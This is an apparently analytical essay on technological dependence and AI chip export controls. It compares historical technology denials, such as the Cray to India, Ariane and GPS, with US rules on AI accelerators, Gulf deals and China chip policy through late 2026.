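Clayton and colleagues find that a leading state can benefit from limiting its own power. Countries that fear coercion restrict imports and subsidise domestic alternatives, even inferior ones. In the simplest version of their model, every country cuts itself off from the leader completely, though all of them would be better off with no coercion and no defences against it. If the leader could credibly promise to demand less, more countries would keep buying from it and it would retain more power overall.

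A leading state wants to promise reliable supply while a customer is still choosing, but it can demand much more once the customer has built its services around the product and let its alternatives decline. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A customer who sees it coming has little reason to trust a promise unless breaking it would hurt the state that made it. Clayton and colleagues argue that institutions such as the World Trade Organization have made such promises more credible by making it harder for the United States and other powers to exploit their position. Countries have less reason to rely on that protection when a leading state ignores the rules.

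AI services pose an additional problem because a company's government can override the promises the company makes. When Anthropic withdrew its two models worldwide after the June 2026 order, business and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, argue that agreed rules are not enough when an outsider controls the technology, because the outsider can always withdraw it. They recommend that dependent states share enough compute to keep critical work running during a disruption. These states would still be dependent, but they could survive a withdrawal long enough to negotiate. In the earlier comparison, a fallback raises the value of refusing. It works even if the supplier breaks its promise, so it is a sounder basis for planning than the supplier's good record.

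### Being first, or using the technology widely?

Some people think the usual limits on a technological lead will not apply to AI because a lead in AI will compound. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI systems can do AI research themselves, the pace of progress depends on the quality of the best available systems. The leader's better systems would improve faster, making even a small lead insurmountable. The first state to build an AI far beyond human ability could then dominate every other state militarily and economically.

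A simple growth rule helps to show what this argument needs. Let A be a developer's AI capability, and suppose it grows at the rate:

dA/dt = k × A^p

If p is greater than 1, progress accelerates even in percentage terms. If two developers have the same k, never copy each other, and one is six months behind, the follower reaches every level six months after the leader. The gap between their levels widens because more progress fits into each six months, even though the delay stays the same. The delay grows only if the leader has another advantage, such as more compute or customers' money to spend on research. It would shrink if the follower copied the leader.

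*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models closed laboratories whose AI speeds up their own research to different degrees. In the model, their capabilities gradually diverge. This shows that compounding could produce a widening lead, but not how likely that is. The parameters are illustrative, and direct measurements do not yet determine the most important ones.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether a small lead would be decisive even in artificial general intelligence (AGI). A very advanced system might overwhelm a country that had only today's AI, but not one whose AI was slightly behind. Military strength may also depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build. The disagreement is largely about how much a state could do with its lead before the follower caught up.

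The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, throughout their economies. This requires many engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary businesses, as well as a few brilliant inventors. Germany led in chemical discoveries in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and chemical processes across many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American companies adopted computers more widely.

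In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), reviewers raise several objections to Ding's argument. Daniel Drezner points out that general-purpose technologies are hard to identify in advance, and that their benefits may take decades, longer than most governments plan for. David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States because its population was smaller. Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger, with total output that reached 71 per cent of the American figure, and that patent data can help identify general-purpose technologies early.

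Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception because it replaces workers so quickly and could drive its own spread. If so, a shortage of engineers would hold countries back less than it did in Ding's cases. They also ask whether reliance on foreign platforms could obstruct adoption. Ding's theory is about how countries become productive, and a country can become more productive with imported technology. But the more it uses that technology, the more it would lose if the supplier withdrew. García-Herrero and Dutta warn that officials often notice their dependence on AI only after it is part of their software, contracts and purchasing systems. A country that put one foreign company's model into every hospital and tax office might gain more from AI than the country that invented it, but it would also be much more exposed to threats from that company's government.

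## What happened when leaders restricted earlier technologies?

In the last century, France sought a computer from the United States, India a supercomputer and Europe a rocket launch, and the US government let each have part of what it had asked for. The usual accounts leave this out. They say that the United States refused and that each buyer then developed its own technology, and many people conclude that denying others a technology creates rivals.

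### France and the Control Data 6600

In the mid-1960s the French Atomic Energy Commission wanted a Control Data 6600, the fastest computer then on sale. The US government refused an export licence in May 1965, according to Inria's *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013), though another history gives May 1966. France had tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and was working towards a hydrogen bomb. Since 1964, American policy had been to block exports that would directly help a strategic nuclear force not committed to NATO.

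A compromise in October 1966 ended the brief ban on civilian use. It let the civilian side of France's atomic energy commission buy American computers, and a year later it had a Control Data 6600. The weapons division remained barred, but France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. Billaud, a member of the weapons project, says French authorities did not support hydrogen bomb research until 1966, so the lack of the computer was probably not the main cause of delay.

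In July 1966 the French government also launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry. Both the refusal and General Electric's 1964 takeover of Bull, France's leading computer maker, strengthened the case for it. The new national company, CII, concentrated on mid-range business computers. Its plans for a very large machine stayed vague, according to Inria, so the programme never produced a substitute for the computer France had been unable to buy. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, found that the government had wanted an ordinary commercial industry but became CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1975 the government decided to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, which an American company controlled, and French computer makers never caught up with IBM.

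The ban on weapons work was still causing problems in 1976, when Kissinger recommended in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that the weapons division be sold a newer Control Data machine. He thought a refusal might slow French weapons development somewhat but could not prevent it, and that France might make do by combining several less advanced American computers it already had. According to a document published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, American officials had consistently told IBM that such sales were forbidden, and IBM then learned that France had ordered a computer from its competitor.

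### India and the Cray

According to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), a minister told India's upper house that the US government had agreed to release the Cray XMP-14 and was withholding only the larger XMP-24. This differs from the popular account, given by The Better India, in which the United States stopped the export of a Cray supercomputer and India built its own instead. The XMP-24 had two processors of the same type as the XMP-14's single one. The minister said that the smaller machine met India's needs, but this is weak evidence because a government that had failed to get the larger one would say the same.

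The United States was worried about nuclear weapons and missiles. It barred the use of Cray supercomputers in space and nuclear research, according to *Fray over Cray*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. India's main nuclear research centre and a defence laboratory therefore built their own machines. The Indian government also founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which produced the PARAM supercomputer within three years. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reports that the PARAM took 300 person-years of work and 370 million rupees, when an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees.

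India got a design it could reproduce for slightly more than the price of one Cray, and C-DAC went on to sell 30 machines, four of them abroad. Unlike a Cray, the PARAM divided a problem among many cheap processors, so programmers had to rewrite software made for a Cray. Some problems are also hard to divide. India had replaced the finished machine but still imported its most important part, the processors, which were at first transputers from a British company.

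### Symphonie and the Ariane rocket

In June 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites, and the following year they asked NASA to launch them. NASA was willing to do so for a fee if both sides agreed that the satellites were experimental. The US government wanted to protect Intelsat, an international satellite network in which an American company then held an effective veto, from regional competitors. It reasonably suspected that Symphonie was more than an experiment, since, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), the project's sponsors had unofficially described it as the start of an operational system.

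The directors of Symphonie, a French and West German satellite project, took NASA's reply as a refusal to launch any commercial version and chose a European rocket, Europa II. The rocket failed in November 1971, and its sponsoring governments cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union could not offer a launch before 1976. France and West Germany accepted American terms in June 1974, and NASA launched both satellites within fourteen months. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the contract allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but no commercial ones. By 1970 the project's expected cost had already risen from $40 million to almost $130 million, and a rule requiring equal shares of the work for French and German firms had caused some of the delays.

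European ministers approved the Ariane rocket on 31 July 1973, and it first flew on 24 December 1979, according to CNES's *Ariane 1 à 4*. Its first four versions made 144 launches with seven failures, and Ariane won most of the world's commercial launch market. According to *The Genesis of Ariane 1*, published by the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, the American terms for launching the Symphonie satellites prompted the project. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, thought that Ariane's supporters could never have won approval if the United States had sold the two launches without special conditions.

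The American terms were only one reason Europe built Ariane. They gave French officials a strong argument, but France had wanted an independent rocket for years, and it still needed a deal its partners would accept and a rocket that worked. Venditti (2019) attributes the failure of earlier European attempts to extremely complicated industrial, financial and political arrangements among the member states. In 1973 West Germany and Britain agreed to Ariane as part of a package that also included the projects they preferred, a laboratory for the Space Shuttle and a maritime satellite. The engineers avoided risky new technology.

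Europe's space programme gained some bargaining power even before it had a reliable rocket. According to the CIA memo, companies outside the United States received none of the work on the first generation of Intelsat satellites but 28 to 37 per cent of the work on the fourth. The CIA thought this was some evidence that building Symphonie had helped European firms win contracts.

Britain, which had doubted the case for a European rocket, cancelled its own small launcher, Black Arrow, in 1971 because American launches were cheaper. Black Arrow reached orbit once, after the cancellation, and Britain has depended on foreign rockets since.

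### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and let civilians in any country use a signal that it deliberately made less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. President Clinton ended this practice in May 2000, but the US government could still deny the signal in a particular region during a war, and other governments had no say in that decision.

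The European Union approved its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002, partly for independence and partly to win business for European industry. American officials objected that some of Galileo's planned signals would overlap with a military GPS signal, which would make it hard to jam one without jamming the other. The two sides settled this in 2004. Galileo began initial services in December 2016, eight years later than planned, and had cost around €10 billion.

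China's government approved the BeiDou satellite navigation system in 1994 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020, at an estimated cost of about $10 billion. The project predates the 1996 incident that a popular account gives as its origin, in which Chinese forces supposedly lost track of missiles near Taiwan because the United States had interfered with GPS. The evidence for that interference is also thin.

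Most countries have not built a satellite navigation system and have little reason to. Serving one more user costs the operator almost nothing, and an ordinary phone can combine signals from several systems. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users hardly noticed because their devices switched to other systems. Rivalry between the countries that built these systems therefore benefited countries that paid for none of them.

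When Britain left the EU, it lost access to the encrypted signal that Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, provides for governments. The EU had built Galileo to avoid depending on a system that others controlled, and now it was restricting access itself. Britain set aside £92 million in 2018 to plan its own system. Although it is a rich country with a space industry, it decided in 2020 that independence wasn't worth the price, which was estimated at between £3 billion and £5 billion.

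### Encryption in the 1990s

American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. In the early 1990s, companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. A 128-bit key, which American customers could buy, has 2^88 times as many. In 1995, a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines.

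When the US restricted encryption exports, foreign users could build on existing work because the mathematics was public and software costs almost nothing to copy. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the strong encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published the source code of a later version on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild it. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption products. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

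No country fell permanently behind, but users who installed the export version of a browser had weak protection for years. In 2015, researchers showed that many websites and browsers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick them into using one. This exposed American users as well as the foreigners the export rules had targeted.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, differs from the other cases because most of the excluded states agreed to the restriction. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and commits members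 to help one another obtain it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate towards disarmament.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Half a century later, nine countries had them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining in 1991. The treaty was not the only reason the number stayed low. Alliances with the United States gave countries such as West Germany and Japan protection without their own nuclear weapons, and the US government put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work.

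The promise of civilian access proved harder to keep. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then agreed to limit sales of plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, since these plants can make material for bombs as well as fuel. Kissinger hoped that selling France the computer would encourage it to support tighter limits. Many developing countries saw the limits as a breach of the bargain. Export limits are not the main reason that only about thirty countries run nuclear power stations today. Countries with a right to civilian technology still need the money to buy a reactor and trained people to run it.

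### What the comparison with oil adds

Oil was an unusual case because the countries that lacked the technology owned the resource. Yew and colleagues compare today's sales of "sovereign" AI with the concessions under which American and British companies produced oil in the Middle East. A concession gave a company exclusive rights to an area in return for payments to the government. In Iran, complicated payment formulas helped the British company turn disputes about control into disputes about accounting.

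From the 1970s, new contracts and nationalisation gave governments formal control of their oil, but they still depended on foreign expertise. Local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' equipment, while engineering and research stayed abroad. Yew and colleagues suggest that governments buying AI should measure how much skill the seller transfers. The Saudi oil company Aramco did something similar after its nationalisation by scoring suppliers on local salaries, training and research.

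Such a measure would distinguish general AI skills from training in one company's products. Nvidia's NeMo, a set of tools for building AI models, is open source, but using it in a finished service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. At that price, licences for a cluster of 4,000 GPUs would cost $18 million a year, and engineers who knew only NeMo would find it hard to switch to other tools.

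AI buyers look worse off than the oil analogy suggests. Yew and colleagues point out that oil companies came to obtain a resource, whereas AI companies present themselves as supplying one. A government that took over an oilfield could expect decades of production, but one that took over a data centre would own chips that soon become outdated and would need the same supplier, or a rival, to replace them.

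### Does denial breed rivals?

| Case | What the leader held back | Response and time taken | Main cost | Who stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French computers | Large computers, later only for weapons work | Hydrogen bomb about three years after the refusal; no equivalent computer | Years of state support for CII | French computer makers |
| Indian supercomputers | The larger Cray; nuclear and space uses | PARAM in three years | 370 million rupees | India, in the most important chips |
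| Symphonie | Commercial use | Ariane flew six years after approval | A rocket programme shared among states | Britain, which gave up its own rocket |
| GPS | Full accuracy until 2000; control of the signal | Galileo in 14 years, BeiDou in 26 | About €10 billion and $10 billion | Most states, with little harm |
| Encryption | Long keys | Copies abroad almost at once | Weak security for ordinary users | No country for long |
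| Nuclear weapons | The weapons, and later some civilian plants | Most states accepted; five built weapons outside the treaty, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up | Inspections and lost options | Most states, by agreement |

The lesson that restrictions create rivals fits Ariane fairly well and the PARAM in part. It fits the Plan Calcul badly, since the plan's funding did not produce a competitive industry. It also fits nuclear weapons badly, since most states that gave them up never became rivals.

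Countries that responded to denial by building a rival technology are famous because they succeeded, so their cases cannot show how often denial produces a rival. Most countries that were denied a technology and never built a rival are forgotten. The Soviet Union is a large exception. Western governments restricted computer exports to it throughout the Cold War, and in the late 1960s it chose to copy IBM's System/360. The copies appeared in the early 1970s, several years after the originals, and Soviet computing never caught up, despite the country's size, determination and excellent mathematicians.

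In the 1990s American officials rejected the sale of a supercomputer to a secret military site in Israel, then allowed it after the government raised the minimum speed that defined a supercomputer (Wisconsin Project, *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*). Controls with a fixed threshold tend to weaken in this way as ordinary machines get faster, although governments can also tighten them. Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* reports that Congress considered doing so after American machines reached Russia and China.

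Testing whether denying states a technology leads them to build their own also requires looking at states that had access. Britain had access to American rockets and abandoned its own, which supports the milder claim that a cheap and dependable supply discourages rivals. Japanese companies, however, built supercomputers to compete with Cray in the 1980s even though Japan could buy American ones, so supply doesn't always have that effect. There are too few cases to tell how much denial changes the odds that a state will build its own technology.

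People also disagree about what counts as failure. *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021) preserves a press report on a later Cray sale to India that fell through. In the report, Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the lost sale a "horror story" for American business and for nonproliferation. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought American policy was vindicated because India had to develop its own supercomputer. Both could be right, because a refusal can create a competitor and still delay a weapon. The delay is useful only if the leader needs that time for something. It is also very hard to measure, and Kissinger could say only that restriction might slow France "somewhat".

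Much of the difference between the cases comes from the technologies themselves. Encryption controls failed quickly because anyone could copy the software once it leaked. Open-weight AI models are just as easy to copy but harder to run. Restrictions on nuclear material lasted much longer because producing it depends on large plants and a few specialised suppliers. Rockets and navigation satellites are also expensive, but several European countries could share the cost.

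Suppliers are also more tempted to refuse access outright when they cannot check how a buyer uses the technology, because they can rely less on the buyer's promises. Inspectors can measure uranium, and NASA could tell whether Symphonie carried commercial traffic, so suppliers could attach conditions to access in both cases. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather can also simulate a warhead, and an outsider may not know which it is doing. A Cray official said the Israeli machine had first been rejected because it "was going into a black hole".

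Control over components may be the most important factor in comparing earlier restrictions with those on AI chips. India was refused a finished supercomputer, but its engineers could still buy processors abroad and connect many of them to build their own. A country that cannot buy accelerators has to use weaker chips, smuggle accelerators in or build its own factory, and leading-edge factories need chipmaking tools that few companies supply.

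## How have governments rationed AI chips?

On 7 October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export the most powerful accelerators, and the equipment for making them, to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of the licences, applies a presumption of denial to most advanced chips bound for China, so it refuses a licence unless the exporter gives a strong reason to grant one.

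The controls also cover chips that never pass through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, American law can apply to a chip made abroad if its makers used American technology, software or equipment, as every leading-edge factory does. BIS can therefore stop TSMC from sending an accelerator from Taiwan to Shanghai.

Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had announced the aim three weeks earlier. American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals, but Sullivan said the country must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies.

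### How a threshold on chip performance works

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × number of bits in each value

The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Link speed mattered because developers train AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 met both tests. It can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia kept the processor, slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip to China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, which became the H800.

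A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and added a test of performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area. The new test was meant to stop sellers from getting round the limit with many small, dense chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP was just under the 2,400 limit for chips of its density.

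| Chip | TPP | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | Not yet made | No, until April 2025 |

The threshold that let the H800 through failed badly, since the H800 had the full processing power of the chip that BIS meant to keep out. The threshold applied to the H20 largely worked, because Nvidia could stay under it only by making the chip's score 85 per cent lower than the H100's. However, the H20 kept fast memory, which made it good at inference. BIS required a licence for it in April 2025. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, explains that their supporters saw the H20 as the last gap in the hardware controls, because AI agents need a great deal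 of inference. The government relented that summer.

### The Diffusion framework

Controls on China alone could be avoided by putting the chips in another country. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

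- Eighteen allies could buy almost freely: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.
- Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and the Gulf states, would each have had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s.
- Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, would have got almost nothing.

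The caps had several exceptions. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H100s and enough for most universities. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its country's cap. Trusted data-centre operators could also apply for standing permission. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. Universal permission was for companies based in the United States or the 18 allies, and limited how much of their computing power they could place elsewhere. National permission was open to companies from the middle group, and limited the total they could install in each country.

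The framework also contained the first American export control on AI models themselves. It applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not to open-weight models. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 30,000 of them would need roughly 96 days to reach 10^26. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of that computing without needing those chips.

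Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 allies, although the EU is a single market. The European Commission immediately objected that the other 17 were no security risk, and Nvidia objected too. The cap was far above what most countries in the middle group had planned to buy, but it mattered a great deal to a few with large ambitions, such as the United Arab Emirates. Every government in the group also learned that the United States ranked it below its neighbours.

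On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, most of whose requirements were due to take effect two days later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the replacement was still largely undefined. For the next eighteen months, exporters were unsure which parts of the old rules still applied.

### Bargains with the Gulf

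The Trump administration turned to agreements with individual governments. On a visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, President Trump announced a partnership under which the Emirates would host an AI campus with a planned power supply of five gigawatts. The Emirati government's main concessions were promises to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, with protections against the diversion of chips. G42, the Emirati AI company, had already removed Chinese equipment from its systems to win American partners.

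The chips came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. At a cautious estimate of 36,000 TPP (total processing performance) per chip, each company's limit comes to 1.26 billion TPP. G42 alone could buy about 1.6 times what the Diffusion framework would have allowed the whole of the United Arab Emirates by the end of 2027.

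The Emirates did better by bargaining than they would have under the caps. Bargaining offers much less to a country that cannot finance an American data centre, and even countries that get a deal will find it hard to plan, because each new purchase needs another approval. The caps were at least public and the same for every country in the middle group.

### The rules at the end of 2026

After a summit with Xi Jinping in late 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has the same processing score as the H100 and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so it stays under the presumption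 of denial. An exporter must also certify that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order;
- production for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users;
- total shipments to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, by sampling if it chooses.

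The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the government also charges a 25 per cent import tariff when they pass through the United States on their way to China.

The US government approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible. By then the Chinese government was rationing the chips too, because it wanted companies to buy Chinese ones. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, and that companies had to keep most of their US allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside mainland China.

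AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, since the chips would be worth $12 billion even at $20,000 each. If the number is right, Chinese restrictions were holding back almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025.

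Chinese companies could also use American chips in other countries. Since November 2023 BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes how the bureau had to restate this in May 2026, because its decision not to enforce the Diffusion framework had left exporters in doubt. But the requirement applied only to shipping chips, so a Malaysian company could buy them lawfully and rent them to a Chinese one.

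The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends the controls to renting chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will supply more than 12 million TPP (roughly 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another country under an arms embargo. Data centres count together if they are linked closely enough to work as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold simply by dividing a customer's work between buildings. Operators who already supply more than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which BIS considers a smaller threat.

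| Destination or user | Position after 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China | Case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips; presumption of denial for stronger ones |
| Chinese companies' own chips abroad | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Licence required, case by case |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence required, except for American-owned companies that meet reporting rules |
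| Gulf states and others on older American control lists | Licence required |
| Most other countries | No licence for ordinary buyers |

Most of the countries that objected to the Diffusion framework are now in the last row. Malaysia and the four countries grouped with it are worse off than before November, and an American cloud company can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. BIS also warns that it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export control system. The same rule formally repeals the Diffusion framework, including its control on model weights. By then the Commerce Department had restricted two finished models by a separate order.

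### What the controls have done

Chinese developers still trail American ones slightly. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The gap also varies by task. British and American institutes tested whether AI models could take over a simulated company network, an attack that takes 32 steps. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

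The effect on the number of chips looks larger. China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, including chips made in its own factories. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year, each weaker than an H100. James reports that Chinese chips now dominate the home market. This is consistent with low output, because both governments have kept Nvidia's best products out. Huawei has also had help from abroad. In 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei accelerator, although TSMC was not allowed to supply the company. BIS now requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and the November rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise.

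Smuggling may account for about a third of all Chinese compute and has weakened the controls considerably. Some suspected routes run through the countries that now need licences. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated whether the company made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps onwards, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. Bills in Congress would have the Commerce Department track chips after sale.

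Chinese developers may also have gained from American models directly. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. In April, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributed DeepSeek's cheap and capable model to better memory management and synthetic, or computer-generated, training data. That data can come from another company's model, so the two explanations may overlap. If copying explains China's progress, the chip controls are working and need only a supplement. They are much less effective if the progress comes from Chinese engineering.

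A rough calculation shows why the seven-month gap cannot settle this. The United States has about 7.2 times as much AI compute as China. If compute in both countries grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent global rate, China reaches each American level about 20 months later, the time compute takes to grow 7.2-fold (3.3^1.65 ≈ 7.2). If better methods, available to both, also triple what each unit of compute can achieve every year, effective compute grows about tenfold a year and the delay falls to about ten months.

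The measured gap is shorter than both results. Distillation, uncounted smuggled chips, computing rented abroad or more skilful engineering under scarcity could explain the difference. American companies may also devote more of their chips to serving customers. Researchers cannot observe how China would have done with four years of free access to Nvidia's chips. The controls also changed several times, Chinese companies stockpiled before new rules took effect, and in 2026 Beijing's import limits added to the shortage. The evidence that controls have kept China short of compute is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how many months they have added to the gap between models.

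### The case for and the case against

BIS argues that advanced models could help an adversary's armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its November rule lists weapons development, cyber-espionage, disruptive cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. Supporters of the controls value even a short delay because American defences could improve in the meantime. They also point out that running a model on a large scale takes compute, so a country with a seventh of its rival's chips could run far fewer copies of an equally good model. Anthropic has argued for strict controls, and its co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might come closer to the leaders if it had unlimited compute. As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in restricting DeepSeek's access to chips, but it is also well placed to judge what DeepSeek lacks.

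Supporters of the controls see leaks as a reason to tighten them. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, argued that controls on physical shipments achieve little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips through the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses similar reasoning and discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. That arrangement was unusual, and the announcement came days after the Treasury secretary criticised the Commerce Department for acting too late against Megaspeed.

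Critics first point to lost sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 decision of April 2025. Jensen Huang, who resigned as its chief executive in November 2026, had long argued that lost sales also help Chinese chipmakers, whose products improve as developers write software for them. He called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in an interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had an obvious interest in those sales, but Beijing's decision to limit H200 imports suggests that Chinese officials also think American chips would slow their own industry.

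The Cairo Review essay puts the cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, without showing how it reached the figure. It objects that the October 2022 controls drew Japan and the Netherlands, which make chipmaking tools, into a dispute they had not chosen. It also argues that leading Chinese AI developers are civilian companies, and that no military contractor would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. The last point is plausible for secret data, but it does not address the worry that a company could train a model in Malaysia and bring the weights home. The essay's more serious objection is that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to a decisive advantage using chips from Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider. Rivalry over chips also makes it harder for the two governments to agree on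 AI safety rules.

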